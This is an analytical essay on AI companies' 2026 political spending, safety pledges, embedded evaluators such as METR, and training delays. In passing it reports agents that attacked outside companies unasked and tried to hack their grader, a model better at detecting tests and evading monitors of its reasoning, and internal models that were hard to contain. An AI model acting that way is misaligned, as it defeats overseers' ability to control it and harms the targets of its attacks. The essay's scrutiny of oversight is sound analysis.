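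After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should primarily be a floor that states could exceed in most areas, a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This reversed much of the draft's approach to the states. Anthropic may have come to agree with its critics, or it may have preferred the October language and dropped it because the draft leaked. Legislators can tell these apart by checking whether the bills Anthropic shows them in private match what Amodei writes in public.

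### Campaign money

Executives and companies also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, usually support candidates instead of bills, but the candidates' views show what sort of law the donors would like. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

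| Donor | Gift | Recipient | Whose money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million each | Leading the Future | Personal |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $25 million in 2025 | Leading the Future | Personal |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First | Personal |
| Anthropic | $20 million in July 2026 | Public First Action, a related nonprofit | Company |
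| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | Its own committees for state elections | Company |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures for Andreessen and Horowitz, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the figure for Amodei. Meta said it was spending the money because inconsistent state laws threatened American innovation.

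The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

After that, the networks grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest bet in November was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite more than $4 million in support. Public First did somewhat better. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists a win in Colorado, where Public First had spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost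 his seat. But in Alabama, a Republican it had backed with $960,000 in the primary lost in November. Most Republicans supported by either network lost, but Democrats did well across the country, so these results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The donors' choices are more informative than the results. Someone who wanted strict state laws would be unlikely to give $25 million to a network trying to override them, so the Brockmans' gift is good evidence of what they wanted. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because an executive's donation isn't company policy. Still, about three months before OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits, a network its president had helped fund campaigned against an author of the RAISE Act. A national rulebook could include audits, so the endorsement and the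 campaign aren't strictly contradictory, but a legislator would be right to ask Brockman and Altman whether they want the same law.

Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action couldn't use its money on elections, so the company didn't directly pay for the campaign to elect Bores. The restriction means less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can free up other donors' money. If a nonprofit had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on research and advertising about AI policy, and Anthropic pays for that work instead, the nonprofit can spend the other donors' $20 million on elections. Anthropic's gift went to a group that wants stricter rules for Anthropic, which makes it better evidence of the company's intentions than another statement about the AI race. But those rules would bind its rivals too, and each $20 million it gave equaled less than three hours of revenue at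 its third-quarter rate.

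## Four leaders' statements compared with what followed

A company's position on a bill depends partly on how legislators wrote the bill. Another way to test a leader is to compare something he said with what his company did afterwards. Any large company does enough in a few months to give both admirers and critics examples, so it helps to decide first what the leader lost or risked by making the statement and what would have shown it to be false.

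| Leader | What he said | What it cost him then | What would have shown it false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | AI companies must slow down, and Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever others do (September 2026) | Some secrecy, and the risk of unwelcome findings | Anthropic admits nobody, or admits evaluators who can't publish |
| Altman | OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did (September 2026) | Almost nothing until rivals slowed | Rivals slow down and OpenAI carries on |
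| Hassabis | A US-led body should test models for 30 days before release, and might coordinate a slowdown (July 2026) | Almost nothing until the body existed | Google fights such a body or keeps its models from the testers |
| Musk | Every laboratory should stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months (March 2023) | Nothing, since he had no such model | He trains one during those six months |

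### Amodei's September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had broken into outside companies in July, attacking targets without being asked to and trying to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

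Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
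3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two depend on other people, so supporting them costs little until those people act.

The first step was already partly under way when Amodei promised it. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before the essay appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The promise therefore required less of him, but the early start also counts slightly in his favor, because Anthropic had let the evaluators in before it could expect public credit for doing so.

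### What the evaluators found, and what Anthropic removed

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR and named two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

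Under METR's new terms, Anthropic also gave up its power to block METR's findings. It can still make METR remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under the older terms. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review, though it removed nothing.

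On November 5 METR published an assessment based on work it had begun in August, before Anthropic announced these terms. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup. This supports the first reason in Amodei's essay, though METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

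The assessment was also awkward for Anthropic. In a public report that August, the company had written that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic would have tried to prevent that comparison if it had invited evaluators only for show.

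But readers can't check how METR reached its main conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to speed up. That is a good reason for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it would also suit one with something to hide.

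Redactions reduce what an insincere company loses by letting inspectors in. In the invented example, such a company would lose 15 because of what inspectors might reveal and gain 10 from being believed. If it could keep half of the damaging material from the public, it would lose only 7.5 and would let the inspectors in. Some of the loss remains because METR has the right to say where a redaction mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

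Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check was directly relevant to Amodei's promises. There may be a harmless explanation, since much research serves both purposes and is hard to classify. Still, a company that was shifting its effort to safety would usually benefit from having someone confirm it.

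Within days of the September essay, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was too small, some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could end its access at will. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

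The November assessment weakens part of this criticism, because a small and socially connected evaluator did publish something unwelcome, but it doesn't address the objection about access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic has set a target of December 15, 2026, for proposing how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence. A proposal that made evaluators' access hard to revoke would constrain Anthropic in a way that the present arrangement doesn't.

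Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" commitments to slow down, because companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Amodei's next essay contained two promises about dates, which are easier to check.

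### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

In the sequel, published on November 30, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but reported that Anthropic had taken several steps to slow itself down. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

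Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work during that time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, was moving more than 100 others, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

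He asked Congress for more than Anthropic was doing alone. His five principles for legislation were:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
- mandatory testing and audits, with a government power to block models
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help improve future ones
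- thresholds that models may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

#### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. At that rate, revenue grows by a third every six weeks. If the delay had pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 25 percent lower than otherwise, a loss of more than $4 billion a quarter at Anthropic's present size. That is close to the worst case, and the real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models, could keep improving them, and had released new ones earlier that month.

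Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news. That is a gain of roughly $120 billion for a company worth around $1.5 trillion. Investors who expected the company to lose a quarter of its future revenue would have sold. But other news may have moved the price, and some investors may have hoped that a careful company would face fewer lawsuits or gentler rules.

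The timing also limited the cost. Lotz notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. If Amodei had announced the delay before the sale, investors could have offered less for the shares, and his announcement would have been better evidence. But he had an innocent reason to wait, because lawyers tell executives to say as little as possible during an offering.

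#### What it did to the race

An action can be expensive for a company and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the second effect separately. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from the group's model, which have wide ranges around them:

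| Measure | Effect on the arrival of dangerous AI |
| --- | --- |
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid AI progress | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, on the same basis from January 2027 | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

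Anthropic continued its other research during the six weeks, so most of the delay doesn't affect the date that matters. Its researchers can keep improving their methods and start the January run with better ones. The shorter wait has a larger effect because it recurs with each new model. If AI is speeding up AI research, every model that comes into use late also delays the next.

These estimates depend on generous assumptions. The figures for the longer wait assume it covers every small improvement to a model, and those for the shorter one assume Anthropic never drops the experiment. Lifland also thinks the estimates slightly understate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland welcomed the waiting period but wanted a longer one, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

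By this reckoning, the widely reported delay barely slows the race, though it could still be informative about Anthropic. The 14-day wait is probably a smaller sacrifice for the company at first, but it has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up.

#### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence about its training schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was going to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

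The reply is a good argument against an outright lie, because a large training run occupies many people, and any of them could reveal that it had started in December. But it doesn't resolve the reader's question, because Anthropic wouldn't need to lie. If it had expected to be busy with other work until January, it could truthfully announce a delay that barely changed its plans. METR's assessment can't settle the matter either, because METR's work at Anthropic ended on October 29. An evaluator would need to see the schedule as it stood before the decision.

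The 14-day wait is easier for someone inside Anthropic to check. METR's assessment records when models became available to most Anthropic employees, which Brinsa considers one of its most useful dates. An evaluator could compare that date with records of who used the model, and for what, over the next 14 days. Anthropic would still decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, so the evaluator would need to check those definitions too.

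The pause in general releases looks expensive because Anthropic can't sell a model widely until it releases it. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the kind of hidden progress Fudenberg and Koh warned about. The 14-day wait limits that advantage only briefly.

#### Two explanations of Amodei's conduct

The innocent explanation is that Amodei is doing as much as one company can manage alone and asking the law for the rest. That would account for the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he wants for everyone. It also fits his belief in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads to others. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz doubts that all of these recruits are reliable, because someone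 who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise what Anthropic is proud of.

The strategic explanation is that Anthropic, with a new Congress about to take up AI regulation, chose measures that it could announce together, define for itself and withdraw later. In February, it had already withdrawn its promise to pause. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but no outsider could hold it to that. He claimed that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

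If OpenAI and Google also adopted a 14-day wait, Anthropic would have less to lose from a longer one. Whether Anthropic then extended its wait would help separate the two explanations, because a company held back by competition should do so.

### Altman's conditional offers

Altman's statements began with an interview with *TIME* in August 2026 and ended with a call on November 30 for limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In September he told OpenAI's staff that the company would slow down if its rivals did, and he was among the leaders who publicly backed Amodei's first essay within hours.

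The remark to staff is a conditional pledge, so its cost depends on how likely rivals were to slow down. In the earlier example, slowing down would cost an insincere company 40 and being believed was worth 10. If the chance that rivals would slow had been 1 percent in January and 10 percent by September, the expected cost would have risen from 0.4 to 4, which is still low enough to make an insincere pledge worthwhile. If Altman repeats the pledge now that Anthropic has announced a delay, the expected cost will rise again. Repeating a conditional pledge as its condition becomes more likely therefore strengthens the signal somewhat, whereas repeating an ordinary admission adds almost nothing.

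OpenAI had slowed down before rivals gave it any reason to. It held back its Astra model in August and halted another rollout in late September. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. These delays followed specific safety problems, so OpenAI might have made them to avoid another scandal. They are weak evidence that it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

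OpenAI also let outsiders look for embarrassing flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and published vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this. The inspection was narrower than METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic, but a company with careless monitoring would have had good reason to avoid either.

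In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It reported that both models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In the system card, it also reported that Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer that had decided to slow down regardless of its rivals might have waited for better monitors. Altman had not promised to slow down on those terms, so the release doesn't contradict him.

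The innocent explanation is that OpenAI stops for dangers it can see but won't give up its position for dangers it can't measure unless others do the same. The strategic explanation is that Altman needed to keep employees who care about safety, and a conditional offer reassured them without delaying anything. Anthropic's delay now partly meets his condition. Altman could fairly answer that one rival postponing one training run isn't a general slowdown. If he does, he should be able to say which companies would have to slow down, for how long, and what proof he would accept.

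### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led body that would set standards for frontier AI and test models for 30 days before release. Industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it, similar to how the United States supervises stockbrokers. The body might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

The proposal was much more specific than his answer at Davos that January. It named a country, a length of time and an institution, so a legislator could turn it into a bill and outsiders could compare Google's later conduct with it.

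The testing period alone would be a fairly small sacrifice for Google. If every company waits 30 days, each release comes a month later, but the order stays the same and companies can keep developing the next model in the meantime. A company could still release as many models a year. The coordinated slowdown would be a much larger sacrifice, but Hassabis's proposal is most specific about the testing period and leaves the slowdown as a possibility that others would have to bring about.

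Google could begin without a new body by giving government testers each new model 30 days before release and publishing the date it did so. That would be a real change, because its earlier record on timing was poor. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, an accusation Google denied.

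Since July, Google has signed the White House Accord, and Hassabis has backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Neither action required Google to delay a model. The company has taken no widely reported position on the December bills, including the one that would require approval before release.

Hassabis has a good excuse for some of this silence, because he runs an AI laboratory inside a much larger company. Sundar Pichai signed the Accord, and Google's lobbyists answer to the parent company. Hassabis may sincerely want a standards body that his employer doesn't. A critic would say the arrangement suits Google very well, since Hassabis can reassure the public while other people decide what the company supports. Either way, his proposal is better evidence about him than about Google, and a listener who wants to predict Google's conduct would learn more by asking Pichai.

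### Musk's pause letter and xAI

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. Musk signed it. He had already incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, and he announced the company in July.

xAI didn't break the letter's terms, despite the appearance of hypocrisy. It had released nothing when the six months ended in September. Its first chatbot, Grok, appeared in November and was weaker than GPT-4.

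The letter was a weak signal of Musk's sincerity because an insincere founder in his position would also have been eager to sign it. OpenAI had GPT-4 and would have lost six months of its lead. Musk was hiring researchers and buying chips, which the letter allowed, so a pause would have helped him catch up.

Musk said he would have paused the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he wanted to build a better kind. He hoped that an AI that sought the truth and was curious about the universe would not want to harm humanity. He also wanted an alternative to OpenAI and Google. By 2023 he had been warning about AI for almost a decade, and he had helped found OpenAI partly out of the same concern.

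If Musk started xAI because, as he said, other companies were too careless, we would expect xAI to have been more careful than they were. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and xAI apologized. The company launched Grok 4 the same week and didn't publish a safety report for it until August. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including children. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter Musk signed, gave xAI an F in July 2026.

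Other evidence favors him. Musk supported California's SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI, when the other big developers opposed it or hesitated. His idea of safety may also differ from what the institute measures. But while he has wanted rules for the whole industry, xAI has done less than its rivals in the absence of those rules. In September 2026 he again endorsed a slower pace, within hours of Amodei's essay. His record is a reason to believe that he supports regulation, but also to expect little from xAI unless the law requires it.

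### Putting numbers on the actions

The earlier calculation of how much an admission should change a listener's mind also works for actions. "Sincere" again means willing to accept limits that bind everyone. The percentages below are rough judgments, and another reader could reasonably choose others. Each row starts from a 30 percent chance of sincerity and shows the effect of one action alone.

| Action | Sincere companies or leaders that would do it | Insincere ones that would | Ratio | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
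| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic gives up its veto over METR's findings | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 63% |
| OpenAI lets outsiders attack its monitoring and publish the results | 45% | 15% | 3.0 | 56% |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff from capabilities to safety and security | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 46% |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait as an experiment | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 39% |
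| Hassabis proposes a testing body | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 39% |
| OpenAI holds back a model after worrying test results | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 36% |
| Musk signs the pause letter | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 36% |
| Altman offers to slow down if rivals do | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 33% |
| Musk founds a new AI laboratory | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 20% |

The staff transfer ranks above the six-week delay because it hurts an insincere company more. Capabilities researchers are among the scarcest people in the industry, so moving them to safety research would set back a company that wanted only to win but help one that wanted better safety research. The figure holds only if the transfers happened as described and the staff don't gradually return to capabilities work. The delay would rank higher in the table if an evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had planned to start in November.

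Musk's founding of xAI is evidence against his sincerity (its likelihood ratio is below 1), but the evidence is weak because a sincere person who thought a pause was impossible might also have started a laboratory.

Multiplying all the ratios for one company is valid only if an insincere company would decide on each action separately. A company that had set out to look responsible before new laws arrived would have planned several of these measures at once, so the second and third are weaker evidence of sincerity than the first. Multiplying Anthropic's four ratios gives 30, which would raise the chance that it is sincere to 93 percent and so overstate the evidence.

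### What employees reported

Employees can see training schedules and test results that outsiders can't. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

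Jacob Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

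Resigning costs more than giving an interview, because someone who leaves one of these companies may give up a great deal of pay and stock, although a few also gain an audience. The news covers those who quit, but rarely the colleagues who saw the same things and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judges current models to be low-risk.

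If the people who build the models are frightened of them, as these accounts suggest, their leaders probably aren't inventing the danger to sell a product. But the same accounts make it harder to believe that the companies are already responding as strongly as the danger requires. Coxon could think Amodei was entirely honest about the risk and still think Anthropic should have stopped.

Axios also reported that Anthropic staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. By that reasoning, its pause in general releases protects the public from misuse but doesn't remove the danger of losing control of a model inside the company.

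Anthropic also told Axios that it might slow down or hold back. Amodei announced the training delay six days later. He wrote that Anthropic had decided on it "recently", so outsiders can't tell whether the decision came before the Axios report. If it did, Anthropic chose to slow down while hardly anyone was watching; otherwise, the company may have been responding to bad press. Anthropic's evaluators could find out by asking to see the date on the decision.
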